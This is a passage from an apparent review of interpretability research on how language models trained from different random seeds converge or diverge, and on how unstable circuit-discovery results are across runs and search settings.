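Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared outputs instead of internals. They took five seeds at each Pythia size and averaged the divergence between their next-token predictions,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta'})$$

over pairs of seeds and 4,662 tokens of text. Agreement did not increase steadily:

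| Training steps | Agreement between seeds | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Little, as every token is still about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | How common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | How to use the context |
| After 2,000 | Rises slowly in larger models | More reliable use of context, including repeated patterns |

The models' loss fell throughout, so from step 256 to 2,000 they all improved while becoming less alike. Their agreement before step 256 is not evidence that they shared circuits for using context, because a model can predict token frequencies without such circuits.

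Larger models converged faster in the last phase, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Models trained from different seeds were most similar on frequent words and on function words such as "the", but ended further apart on rare words than at the start. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may stabilise training, but so far the only evidence is that the last phase begins at about the time these heads form.

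Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa also peaked early, at about 0.7 near step 1,000, and then settled at about 0.5. If the models chose each of four answers equally often, a kappa of 0.5 would mean that two seeds gave the same answer to 62.5% of the questions.

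*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) compared Pythia's predictions with how often each token followed the same context in the training data. At the two larger model sizes, the predictions of models trained from different seeds were closer to each other than to those frequencies, so the models depart from the data in similar ways. This may be because they use the same method, or just because they have the same architecture.

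### Generalising from one model

Trott compares a trained model to one member of a sample. Researchers making a claim about its circuits therefore have to specify which population of models the claim covers, such as other seeds of the same architecture, and what should recur in those models. Bali and colleagues similarly conclude that, without checks on other training runs, a reported circuit may be an accident of one run.

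Failing to find a circuit in a second model doesn't prove that it is absent, because the search is unreliable. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applied two search methods to the same models and tasks. On average, only 23% of the components that appeared in either method's circuit for a task appeared in both. Circuits that one method found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 56%.

The circuit found also depends on the settings of the search method. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) extracted 330 circuits for one task from the same small GPT-2 model while varying the search settings. Of the 464 connections that appeared at least once, only 7 appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. Researchers need to repeat the search within each model and measure how much the circuits vary before attributing a difference between models to the seed.
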